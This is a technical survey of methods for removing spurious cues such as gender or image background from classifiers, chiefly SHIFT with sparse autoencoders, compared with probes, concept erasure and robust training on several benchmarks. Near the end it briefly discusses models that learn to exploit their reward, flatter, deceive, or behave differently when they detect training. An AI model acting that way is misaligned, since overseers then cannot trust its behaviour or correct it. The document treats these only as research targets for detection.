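# Removing Spurious Cues from Classifiers with Sparse Autoencoders, Linear Probes, Concept Erasure and Robust Training

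## Spurious cues and the information each method needs

A classifier is a model that assigns a label to an input, and it usually learns its rule from labelled examples. The examples give the right label for each input but not the reason for it. If some irrelevant property of the inputs happens to go along with the label, a rule based on that property fits the examples just as well as the rule the designers intended, and training may well produce that rule instead. Researchers study this failure under several names, including shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the communities using these names mostly cite their own members.

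In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) selected only male professors and female nurses from a collection of professional biographies, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They trained a classifier to tell the two professions apart using the internal activity of a small language model, Pythia-70M, then tested it on biographies in which all four combinations of profession and gender were equally common. The classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Its predictions matched the person's gender (professor for men, nurse for women) 87.4% of the time.

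Those two figures show that the classifier had mostly learned gender. If $a$ is its accuracy on people who match the training pattern and $b$ is its accuracy on male nurses and female professors, then $(a+b)/2 = 0.619$ and $(a+1-b)/2 = 0.874$, which gives $a \approx 99\%$ and $b \approx 24\%$.

Gender is a *spurious cue* here, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but the designers don't want the classifier to use it. The *task label* is the one the classifier should predict (profession), and the *cue label* records whether the cue is present. The training data are an *ambiguous set* because the cue and task labels always agree. The test data are a *balanced set*, in which every combination of the two labels is equally common. *Disambiguating data* are labelled examples in which the two labels disagree, such as a handful of female professors, so relying on the cue produces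 errors.

Statistics alone are not enough to determine which property is spurious. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, call a feature spurious if it predicts the label without being causally related to it. Marks and colleagues emphasize intention, so a signal can be a problem because nobody intended the classifier to use it, however well it predicts. On the ambiguous set, gender and profession predict the label equally well, so a person has to specify which one the classifier was meant to use.

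### Four test beds

Most of the evidence on cue removal comes from four datasets. One is *Bias in Bios*, the source of the professors and nurses example. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected its 397,340 online biographies across 28 occupations and inferred each subject's gender from the pronouns. The task is to predict the occupation from the text after the opening sentence, which states the occupation. Gender is the cue.

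Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by combining photographs of birds with photographs of landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The spurious cue is the background, water or land, which matches the type of bird in about 95% of the training images.

In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the spurious cue is gender. Women make up 94% of the blond faces, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

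MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The cue is a negation word in the second sentence, such as "never" or "nothing". These words are disproportionately common in contradictions because of how crowdworkers wrote the data.

Of these datasets, MultiNLI is the hardest to judge. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, point out that a classifier might need negation words to do the task properly, in which case removing every trace of them would be a mistake. Waterbirds doesn't have this problem, because a classifier doesn't need the background to classify the bird.

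### Why average accuracy hides the problem

Each combination of task label and cue label defines a group, so Waterbirds has four groups and MultiNLI, with three task labels, has six. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy across these groups. The group sizes below are the Waterbirds training counts that Holstege and colleagues list. The accuracies are invented to compare a classifier that uses only the background with one that relies mostly on the bird but also uses the background.

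| Group | Images | Background alone | Partial reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,486 | 100% | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0% | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0% | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,069 | 100% | 99% |
| Average over all 4,795 images | | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| Worst group | | 0% | 60% |

A classifier that uses no information about the birds scores 95%. A second classifier misclassifies 40% of the waterbirds on land, but that is only about 22 images, so these errors lower its average accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

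Results from real models are much like those in the last column. Sagawa and colleagues found that models with ordinary training had 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI. The same models were at least 99.9% accurate on every group of their *training* data, so they had fitted the exceptions but generalized poorly from them to new examples.

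Delzer and Bender stress that checking on held-out data is no safeguard if those data contain the same correlation, because average accuracy stays high throughout model selection. Measuring worst-group accuracy may not help much either, because the worst group may contain few examples. The Waterbirds validation split that Holstege and colleagues use contains 13 waterbirds on land, so a single image changes worst-group accuracy by almost eight points.

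### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

Deleting gendered words from the biographies does not fully remove the gender cue, because the remaining text also contains clues to gender and no word list covers them all. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". For each occupation, they measured the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified the occupation for women and for men. With the gendered words left in, that gap correlated with the share of women in the occupation at 0.82 to 0.86, depending on the type of classifier. With the words removed, the correlation was still 0.71 to 0.74.

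The methods compared here mostly act inside the network or on its training. An *activation* is the vector $x$ that a network computes for an input at a given layer. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, fitted on activations. It computes a score $w \cdot x + c$ and predicts one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The professor-or-nurse classifier was a linear probe on a language model.

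Why would a probe prefer the cue when the task signal is also there in the activation? Holstege and colleagues trace part of the answer to the usual penalty on large weights. Take the directions along which the activations vary, with variance $\lambda_k$ along direction $k$, and let $v_k$ be the probe's weight once that direction has been rescaled to unit variance. The penalty then equals

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

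A probe can use a high-variance direction with a smaller weight, which training tends to favor. If the background of a photograph shifts the activation more than the shape of the bird does, the probe can therefore favor the background even where the two predict equally well. *Whitening* removes this advantage by rescaling the activations so that every direction has the same variance. In tests, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. This fits the suspicion that negation, the spurious cue in MultiNLI, is not "simple" in the sense of having high variance.

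A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) offers a different way into the activation. It is a model, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$x = \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction of length one, and $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is how strongly that direction is present in this activation. A direction together with its strength is an *SAE latent* (called a "feature" in many papers). The vector $b$ is a constant offset, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the *SAE error*, the part of the activation that the autoencoder does not reconstruct. The dictionary has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-70M with 64 times as many.

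With so many directions available, exact reconstruction would be easy and uninformative. Training therefore minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. In the Pythia SAEs, this penalty is a multiple $\lambda$ of the summed strengths (an L1 penalty). For a single latent considered alone, if the activation contains an amount $p$ of its direction, the best strength $f$ minimises $(p-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = \max(0,\, p - \lambda/2)$. Small amounts therefore give a strength of exactly zero, so most latents are off for most inputs. The hope is that the few that are on correspond to something a person can recognise, such as female-associated words in a biography, but the objective doesn't guarantee this.

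*Ablation* means setting a latent, a neuron or a direction to zero or to its average value. Marks and colleagues zeroed the latents and set neurons to their averages. When the SAE and the probe sit at the same layer, the effect of ablating a latent is easy to write down, because the probe's score splits into parts:

$$w \cdot x + c = \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w \cdot v_i) + w \cdot b + w \cdot \epsilon(x) + c.$$

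Zeroing latent $i$ removes only the term $f_i(x)(w \cdot v_i)$. The term $w \cdot \epsilon(x)$ remains, so any information about gender that the SAE failed to capture still reaches the probe.

### What each method has to be given

The methods differ at least as much in what they need as in how they work. Four of them use the SAE or the geometry of the activations:

- SHIFT, from Marks and colleagues, ablates the latents that a person judges irrelevant to the task.
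- Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replace the person with a language model, or else pick the latents that matter most to a second probe trained on the cue.
- LEACE, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, introduced, changes the activations as little as possible while making the cue unrecoverable by any linear classifier.
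- SPLINCE, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes it, does the same while preserving the covariance between activations and task label.

The remaining methods change how the classifier is trained. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by the labels they need. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) refits only the network's last layer, using a group-balanced sample. Just Train Twice (JTT) uses the examples that a first model misclassifies as a stand-in for the small groups and gives them more weight when training a second model. EIIL also starts from a first model and uses its behaviour to infer a division of the data. GEORGE estimates the groups by clustering activations, and ExMap does so by clustering heatmaps that show which parts of an image drove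 the prediction.

| Method | Task labels | Cue or group labels | Trained SAE | Judgement of latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with or without whitening | Yes | None | No | None |
| GEORGE, ExMap | Yes | None | No | None |
| JTT, EIIL | Yes | Group labels on validation data | No | None |
| DFR | Yes | Group labels on held-out data, to draw a balanced sample | No | None |
| Group DRO | Yes | A group label for every training example | No | None |
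| LEACE | Only for the classifier | Cue labels to fit the eraser, none to apply it | No | None |
| SPLINCE | Yes, also for the eraser | Cue labels to fit the eraser | No | None |
| SHIFT | Yes | None | Yes | A person, latent by latent |
| SHIFT with an automatic judge | Yes | None | Yes | A language model, given the concepts by name |
| SAE latents chosen by a cue probe | Yes | Cue labels | Yes | None |

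Several of the methods marked "None" in the third column still need the data to contain exceptions to the spurious correlation, even if nobody has labelled them. The amount of computing needed for SAEs also varies, which the SAE column doesn't show. Training a suite of SAEs takes a large one-off amount of computing, but a suite was already public for Gemma-2-2B, the other model that Marks and colleagues tested.

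### Is the cue known, and does any labelled data break its link with the task?

Group DRO, DFR and the linear erasers all require someone to have identified the cue, because it can't be labeled otherwise. Delzer and Bender note that the literature usually assumes group labels are available, though they rarely are in practice. They also tried to obtain the labels automatically by clustering heatmaps, but found that this worked poorly for complex features and very small groups.

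*UNMASK* (2026) counts a label $y$ and an attribute $a$ as a spurious pair when $P(y \mid a) \neq P(y)$ in the training data. In CelebA, 14.9% of all faces are blond, compared with 2.0% of the men and 24.2% of the women, so blond hair and gender count as a spurious pair. A legitimate attribute would pass the same test. A trained model may also use only some of the attributes that pass, so *UNMASK* treats the model's reliance on them as a separate question for causal analysis.

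Whether any labelled data break the link is a different matter, and it can defeat a method even when everyone knows the cue. Garg and colleagues give a formula that shows how. Suppose cue and task label agree in a fraction $\rho$ of the training data, and a first model follows the cue except in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. Among that model's errors, the share of examples in which cue and task disagree is

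$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With Waterbirds-like values, $\rho = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the share is about 72%, although exceptions are only 5% of the data. JTT can therefore work without group labels on its training set. When $\rho = 1$, as in the set of male professors and female nurses, the share is zero because there are no exceptions and every error is noise.

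Cue labels do not help on that set. Two of Group DRO's four groups would be empty, and linearly erasing gender would erase profession too. *LEACE* proves that a label is linearly unrecoverable exactly when all its classes have the same mean activation. In this set, the mean for men is also the mean for professors, so making the gender means equal makes the profession means equal. An eraser fitted on other biographies, with gender labels and a mixture of professions, avoids this problem but requires disambiguating data.

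The hardest case is when the cue is unknown and no available example separates it from the label. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT for this case and argue that it is realistic. The examples of each class may come from different sources, as when hospitals differ both in their equipment and in how many of their patients are ill. Marks and colleagues also cite a worry about language models trained on human feedback, where "the overseer approves" and "the behaviour is desirable" may predict the reward equally well. Whitening can also be used here, but only by assuming that the high-variance directions are the spurious ones. Without a balanced set, users also can't measure how much a classifier relies on the cue, before or after the repair. Marks and colleagues could measure the 61.9% in the biographies experiment because Bias in Bios includes gender labels.

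## Ablating latents that a person judges irrelevant

Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) for training data in which the cue and the task label always agree. The method ranks SAE latents by how much the classifier depends on them. A person inspects the top-ranked latents and marks the ones irrelevant to the task, and the experimenters set those to zero. They can then refit the classifier on the same data.

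The test task is the professor-or-nurse example, in which the training data contains only male professors and female nurses. A language model computes an activation for every token (a word or a piece of a word) in a biography. The experimenters average these activations over the biography, and a logistic regression, the *head*, takes the average as input. The language model's weights never change.

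### Attributing the loss to latents

The first step needs a number for how much the classifier relies on each latent. Write $C(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label $y$, and $m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x)$ for its loss. The *indirect effect* of a latent with strength $a$ is the change in loss when the experimenter forces that latent to zero and lets the rest of the computation run as usual:

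$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; x) = m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 0)) - m(x).$$

A positive value means that the loss rises without the latent, so the latent was helping the classifier reach the right answer. On the ambiguous set, a latent for the word "she" helps in the same way as a latent for "RN" (registered nurse), because the indirect effect measures how much the classifier uses a latent and does not measure whether it should.

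Computing this exactly takes one run of the model per latent, which is far too slow for the roughly 620,000 latents in Pythia-70M's 19 SAEs. One SAE covers the embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token before any further computation. Each of the six layers has three more: one for the output of attention, which moves information between tokens, one for the output of the MLP, which processes each token separately, and one for the residual stream, the running total to which both of these add.

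Marks and colleagues therefore estimate the effects from gradients. They rewrite each activation inside the model as its SAE reconstruction plus the SAE error. This changes no numbers, but it turns the latent strengths into variables with gradients of their own. The cheapest estimate, *attribution patching*, extends the slope of the loss at the current value of $a$ in a straight line down to zero:

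$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = -a \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

A backward pass gives this for every latent at once. But the slope at the current value can be a poor guide to how the loss changes as a latent goes to zero. If the classifier is already confident, a latent that matters a great deal can look negligible. Suppose the correct label wins by a margin of $s = 6$ and one latent supplies 5 of those points. With the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, removing the latent raises the loss from 0.002 to 0.313, an effect of 0.31. The straight-line estimate is only 0.012, because the loss curve is almost flat at $s = 6$.

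The remedy is to average the slope over ten points between zero and the current value, a version of a technique called integrated gradients:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = -a \cdot \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=0}^{9} \left. \frac{\partial m}{\partial a} \right|_{ka/10}.$$

In the same example this gives 0.38, which is somewhat too high but roughly the right size. Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on a grammar task. Attribution patching was accurate at most sites but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients did much better there, so they used it, although it takes more computation because latents that feed into one another need separate passes.

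To score each latent, the experimenters sum its estimated effects over all the tokens of a biography, then average these sums over biographies. They keep the latent if the absolute value of its score exceeds a threshold (0.1 for Pythia-70M). This leaves 67 latents for Pythia-70M and 46 for Gemma-2-2B, few enough to inspect one by one.

### Inspecting, zeroing and refitting

Marks and colleagues looked up each latent in Neuronpedia, a website showing the passages that activate a latent most strongly and the words it makes more likely. They removed an attention latent in Pythia's circuit that responds to female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words such as "husband" and "née", but kept a residual-stream latent that responds to "nurse" and "RN". Many of the others detect gendered pronouns or names, and one responds to passages about science and academia. They judged 55 of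 the 67 Pythia latents and 43 of the 46 Gemma latents irrelevant to the task.

They also tried to do the same with neurons, the individual coordinates of the activations, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. For example, one neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and also to any token in a sentence that contained capital letters or numbers. In a separate exercise, volunteers from a Slack channel for machine learning researchers rated each unit's interpretability from 0 to 100. The 30 most influential latents for this task averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for random latents and 36.0 for the 30 most influential neurons.

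Many of Gemma's SAEs contain latents that are active mainly on the special token marking the start of a text. These latents can have large indirect effects, but Marks and colleagues excluded them from the annotation and left them active because nobody could say what they represent. Ablating only the latents that a person can interpret leaves in place any others that carry the cue.

The inspection also uses text from outside the task, because Neuronpedia draws its examples from a large general corpus. Marks and colleagues stress that this text has no labels, but it surely mentions some male nurses and female professors. One critic suggested that people can interpret the latents mostly because of such examples, which would mean SHIFT depends more on disambiguating data than it appears to. A member of the SHIFT team replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would very likely have been enough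 to interpret them. That is plausible for a latent that responds to "she" but less obvious for subtler cues.

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method for removing cues that nobody has identified in advance, but they judged the latents themselves, after building a dataset around gender. Their experiment therefore shows only that people who know the cue can recognise it in a list of latents.

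After the judging, the experimenters set the marked latents to zero at every token and rerun the model, so later layers work from the altered activations. In the optional last step, they collect the head's inputs from this altered model and fit a new logistic regression on the same male professors and female nurses.

### Results on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with several controls. *Random ablation* zeroes as many latents as SHIFT does, chosen at random. The *feature skyline* uses the balanced set's gender labels to find the 55 or 43 latents in the circuit that contribute most to predicting gender, then zeroes them. The *neuron skyline* does the same with neurons but sets them to their averages instead of zero. The *oracle* is a classifier trained on balanced data. The figures below are percentages on the balanced set. "Gender" is how often the prediction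 matches the person's gender, so 50 is ideal.

| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random ablation | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
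| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, head refitted | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With the head refitted, SHIFT comes within three points of the oracle's worst-group accuracy on Pythia and within a fraction of a point on Gemma. Marks and colleagues claim on their project page that SHIFT matches training on balanced data, which is correct for average accuracy.

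Gemma's starting point of 18.2% is close to a worst case and shouldn't be taken as its typical behaviour. For Pythia-70M, the experimenters chose the layer that the head reads (layer 4) by accuracy on held-out ambiguous data, which a real user could also do. Many Gemma layers did equally well by that standard, so for this one choice they used the balanced set and picked the layer where the original classifier generalised worst, because they wanted the most room for improvement.

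Without refitting, the Gemma classifier nearly stops following gender overall, but its accuracy on the worst group is only 50.0%. By the arithmetic in the first section, profession accuracy of 76.0% and gender agreement of 51.5% imply about 77.5% accuracy on people who fit the training pattern and 74.5% on the exceptions. The worst group must be one of the two exception groups, because otherwise its partner would need an accuracy of 105%. Accuracy on the other exception group is then about 99%.

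A shifted threshold would produce this pattern. Latent strengths are never negative, so each latent pushes the score in only one direction, and zeroing it removes that push. If the removed latents mostly pushed towards "nurse", every biography's score moves towards "professor", and the head's old constant term no longer puts the threshold between the two classes. The old weights were also poorly suited to what remained after 43 of the 46 influential latents were removed. Refitting can correct the constant and put more weight on the remaining profession signals.

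It is unclear how much of SHIFT's success comes from the person's judgement. Marks and colleagues argue that the choice of latents was optimal or nearly so, since SHIFT without refitting does about as well as the feature skyline. But the two sets of latents had to overlap heavily. Any two choices of 55 latents out of 67 share at least 43, and any two choices of 43 out of 46 share at least 40. The random ablation doesn't settle the matter either, because it draws from all the latents in the model, most of which have no influence on the classifier. A more telling control would zero a random 55 of the 67. On Pythia, the human selection beats the skyline on the worst group, by 76.0% to 62.9%, perhaps because the skyline ranks latents by their contribution to gender and ignores whether they also help with profession. On Gemma, the skyline is ahead by almost seven points, although the two selections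 differ by at most three latents.

On Gemma, the neuron skyline makes the classifier worse than before. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in predicting gender also help to predict profession, which is a real disadvantage of neurons. But the comparison fixes the number of units at 55 or 43, and in the same paper's grammar experiments, about 100 latents explained most of a behaviour, while it took around 1,500 of Pythia's neurons to explain half of it. The experiment shows that SAE latents concentrate the cue in a small number of units, but it doesn't rule out a good repair that uses many more neurons.

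### Concept bottleneck probing

One competitor in the same experiment needs no cue labels and no SAE. *Concept bottleneck probing* (CBP) asks the user to name concepts that *are* relevant to the task and then prevents the classifier from seeing anything else. Marks and colleagues adapted it from work on medical image classifiers. They chose 20 keywords, ten about nursing (such as "hospital", "triage" and "medication") and ten about academia (such as "tenure", "dissertation" and "grant"). For each keyword they took the language model's activation and subtracted the average over all 20, which gives concept vectors $c_1, \dots, c_{20}$. A biography with averaged activation $x$ then becomes a list of 20 cosine similarities,

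$$z_j = \frac{x \cdot c_j}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert c_j \rVert},$$

and a logistic regression trained on the ambiguous set predicts the profession from these 20 numbers alone.

Some gender information can still remain. A language model learns the word "nurse" from text in which nurses are mostly women, so its vector for "nurse" may point partly in a female direction. CBP's predictions matched gender 60.1% of the time on Pythia-70M, but only 50.1% of the time on Gemma-2-2B.

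Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison on Gemma-2-2B and extended it to Gemma-2-9B. They also list results for Pythia-70M, but these are probably not an independent replication, because the SHIFT accuracies match the original ones to the decimal even though they report 49 selected latents and Marks and colleagues removed 55. The table below therefore takes its Pythia figures from the original experiment.

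| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, Yin and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBP | 67.7 | 86.7 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 50.0 | 43.7 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT, head refitted | 89.0 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| Oracle | 91.9 | 93.1 | 91.7 | 90.5 |

On Gemma-2-2B, CBP beats SHIFT without refitting (86.7% against 50.0%) but loses to SHIFT with refitting (92.9%). The second comparison is fairer because CBP always trains its head on the restricted representation. The lead of SHIFT with refitting shrinks from 21 points on the smallest model to about 6 on Gemma-2-2B, and on Gemma-2-9B CBP is slightly ahead. A better language model seems to produce cleaner concept vectors, so that 20 well-chosen words work as well as inspecting dozens of latents.

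CBP requires the user to list everything the classifier may use, which is easy when classifying nurses and professors but much harder for tasks where nobody can list all the relevant signals. With SHIFT, the user only has to recognise irrelevant signals in a list that the method supplies.

### Why the refitted head does not relearn gender

Refitting the head looks risky because the new head trains on the same data that led the old one to rely on gender. In every example, gender still predicts the label as well as the intended feature does. If the ablation had left gender as easy to read as before, the new head would presumably have relied on it again.

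A simplified calculation shows why partial removal can be enough. Suppose the average activations of female nurses and male professors differ by the sum of a profession part $\delta_t$ and a gender part $\delta_g$, which are at right angles to each other. After one step of plain gradient descent from zero weights on equally large classes, the weight vector of logistic regression points along $\delta_t + \delta_g$. A person's profession then moves the score in proportion to $\lVert \delta_t \rVert^2$, and their gender in proportion to $\lVert \delta_g \rVert^2$. If the gender part is twice as long as the profession part, gender counts four times as much as profession, and the classifier gets male nurses wrong. Removing 80% of the gender part reduces its length to 0.4 times that of the profession part. Gender then counts only 0.16 times as much as profession, and the classifier gets male nurses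 right even though a fifth of the gender part remains.

Marks and colleagues trained the head with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each coordinate, so the exact squares don't carry over to their experiment, though the direction of the effect should. They also trained for only one pass through the data, which gives the head little time to develop the large weights needed to use a faint signal. The results fit this account. After refitting, the accuracy gap between people who fit the pattern and the exceptions is about 4 points on Pythia, down from 75, and about 5 on Gemma, down from 64.

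This protection depends on the cue becoming weaker than the task signal, and the ambiguous data can't show whether it has. On Gemma, gender agreement rises slightly with refitting, from 51.5% to 52.4%. A rise this small is harmless, but a user without a balanced set couldn't detect a large one.

The SAE error is the most obvious place for part of the cue to survive, since SHIFT doesn't change it. In an early version of the paper, Marks and colleagues described the errors as a "relatively significant" share of the variance. In the residual stream at layer 4, where Pythia's head reads, the SAE explains 88% of the variance, leaving 12% in the error. A cue with two values can be perfectly legible with very little variance, so 12% is more than enough to encode gender. The errors also carry information that the model uses, since deleting the residual-stream errors in the grammar experiments severely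 disrupted its performance.

Yin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether the SAE error matters in this task. Their method, CircuitLasso, finds influential latents at a single layer by fitting a sparse linear classifier to the latents, and a person then picks out the gendered ones, as in SHIFT. The head takes the remaining latent strengths directly as input, without converting them back into an activation, so the SAE error never reaches it. With refitting, gender agreement was 50.6% on Pythia-70M (52.0% for SHIFT in the same study), 52.8% on Gemma-2-2B (52.4%) and 50.5% on Gemma-2-9B (51.3%). Agreement was almost the same without the error, but CircuitLasso also differs from SHIFT in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the error's effect.

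All these figures measure how much the classifier uses gender, not whether the activations still encode it. A probe trained on gender labels might well recover gender after the ablation. This may not matter for a fixed classifier, but it matters more if someone later trains the head for longer or trains another classifier on the same ablated activations.

### The objection that single words give the answer

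The most damaging criticism of the experiment is that the task doesn't require an SAE. Bias in Bios takes its gender labels from the pronouns in the text, so the cue is in a few words that anyone could list. Critics reran the Pythia experiment to test how well a method that used only those words would work.

They began with the ablation itself. Of the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues removed, 10 belong to the SAE on the embeddings. At that point the model hasn't yet combined any information from neighbouring words, so a latent there can represent little more than the identity of the token, and on average only about three latents are active per token. The critics zeroed just these 10 latents, then just the other 45:

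| Latents zeroed in Pythia-70M, head not refitted | Profession (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| The 10 embedding latents | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| The 45 other latents | 84.0 | 58.5 |

Ablating ten latents for individual words produces most of the effect. Ablating the deeper latents also helps, but less than ablating the ten when each set is ablated alone.

The critics then tried a method without SAEs. They deleted pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary probe on the ambiguous set. At layer 1 of the model, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with refitting (93.1% and 89.0%).

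Averaging over tokens explains part of this. If the head reads the average of the token embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_T$, its score is

$$w \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t + c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot e_t + c.$$

When a classifier uses only the embeddings, each word adds a fixed amount to its score, whatever the context. Deleting "she" from the text removes that word's contribution, and zeroing an embedding latent for "she" has nearly the same effect. The critics found that, for a different language model, a classifier of this kind was good enough by itself. Trained on the embeddings of the ambiguous set without the gendered words, it was 92.7% accurate on balanced data. A classifier trained on the embeddings of balanced data reached only 89%, so chance probably raised the first figure a little.

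One of these results favours SHIFT. When the critics read from layer 4, as Marks and colleagues had, word deletion gave only 86.5%, which is better than the original classifier but well short of the 93.1% that SHIFT achieved at the same layer with refitting. A user with only ambiguous data would have had no obvious reason to prefer layer 1. But SHIFT might also have done better at layer 1, and a method that requires a suite of SAEs should beat a word list by more than the difference that changing layers makes.

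The success of word deletion is compatible with the finding by De-Arteaga and colleagues that a similar deletion left much of the gender cue in place. They measured a trend across 28 occupations, whereas the critics tested only nurses and professors, two occupations with very different vocabularies. Once the pronouns are gone, words such as "hospital" and "university" separate this pair far more strongly than any remaining trace of gender does, so the probe relies on them. Word deletion works well here but may work poorly for occupations with similar vocabularies, such as surgeons and physicians.

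### Marks's reply and the harder tests

Marks agreed that a simpler method can match SHIFT's performance on Bias in Bios using the same information. He then distinguished two questions that such an experiment can answer. The first is whether the method works as intended. SHIFT could have failed here if the ablations had removed too little information and the refitted head had found gender again, but this didn't happen. The second is whether the method outperforms simpler alternatives, and the word-deletion result was evidence that SHIFT doesn't. Marks added that people often underrate the second question.

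Marks also considered the most natural defence of SHIFT, which is that no word list can capture some cues and there is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail on those. He called this shaky, since SHIFT may have succeeded on the biographies only because zeroing those latents amounted to deleting gendered words. In that case, it would fail wherever word deletion fails. He saw very weak evidence against this possibility in the results that don't involve embedding latents, including the Gemma experiment, which used no embedding SAE. But a latent in a later layer can also be a pronoun detector, as many in Pythia's circuit were. He did claim that SHIFT, unlike a word list, can expose a cue that nobody had noticed.

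The need for SAEs at many sites may also have been specific to the original setup. Karvonen and colleagues, who automated SHIFT to evaluate SAEs, got good performance with a single SAE of a newer type. Using one SAE reduces the resources the method needs, but it doesn't change how the method compares with word deletion.

Marks suggested comparing SHIFT with word deletion on another dataset from that work, Amazon reviews, which are labeled with both a rating and a product category. The critics wanted to go further, arguing that researchers have focused on how well a method separates two concepts and thought too little about which concepts are worth separating. They thought gender and profession, or a review's sentiment and its product category, were too different from the pairs that matter for safety, such as doing what a person wants and doing what looks good to that person.

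The critics proposed tests in which the language model has to compute the relevant signal and no single word reveals it. One test is to use SHIFT to improve a probe that detects deception by a language model. The critics said success would conclusively prove that SHIFT is useful. Another test involves reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A researcher would find the latents that most affect the score, remove those that raise it for flattery, and check whether language models trained with the edited reward model flatter less. Marks and colleagues had suggested something similar, and the critics knew of no one who had tried it.

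The most demanding proposal is to inspect the latents behind models' behaviour to distinguish models that behave identically in training but pursue different aims. Researchers could build such models deliberately, for instance one that has learned to exploit its reward, or one that detects when it is in training and acts differently afterwards. In every case, the critics asked for a comparison with tools that need fewer resources, including linear probes and deleting tokens, and for an improvement large enough to justify the extra resources and complexity of training SAEs.

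## Scoring cue removal automatically

How well SHIFT works depends on the SAE. Ablating a few latents removes gender and leaves profession intact if those latents carry only gender, but the repair goes badly if they also carry profession. Researchers had mostly compared SAEs by sparsity and reconstruction error, which are easy to compute but don't show whether the latents match concepts that a person would recognise. There is also no list of a language model's true concepts to check against. Karvonen and colleagues instead evaluated SAEs by running SHIFT on the same task with each one and measuring how well the repair worked. To do this for many SAEs, they had to replace the person who judges the latents.

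### Spurious Correlation Removal

Their main metric, *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR), starts as SHIFT does, with a linear probe trained on an ambiguous set such as male professors and female nurses. This is the *biased probe*. The next step is to rank the latents. Because the SAE and the probe sit at the same layer, latent $i$ adds exactly $f_i(x)(w \cdot v_i)$ to the probe's score, and the ranking needs no gradients. The *attribution* of a latent is the difference in this contribution between inputs with the concept and inputs without it:

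$$I_i = (w \cdot v_i)\,(\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-}),$$

where $\bar f_i^{\,+}$ and $\bar f_i^{\,-}$ are the latent's average strengths on the two kinds of input. A latent that is equally active on both gets zero, however much weight the probe gives its direction.

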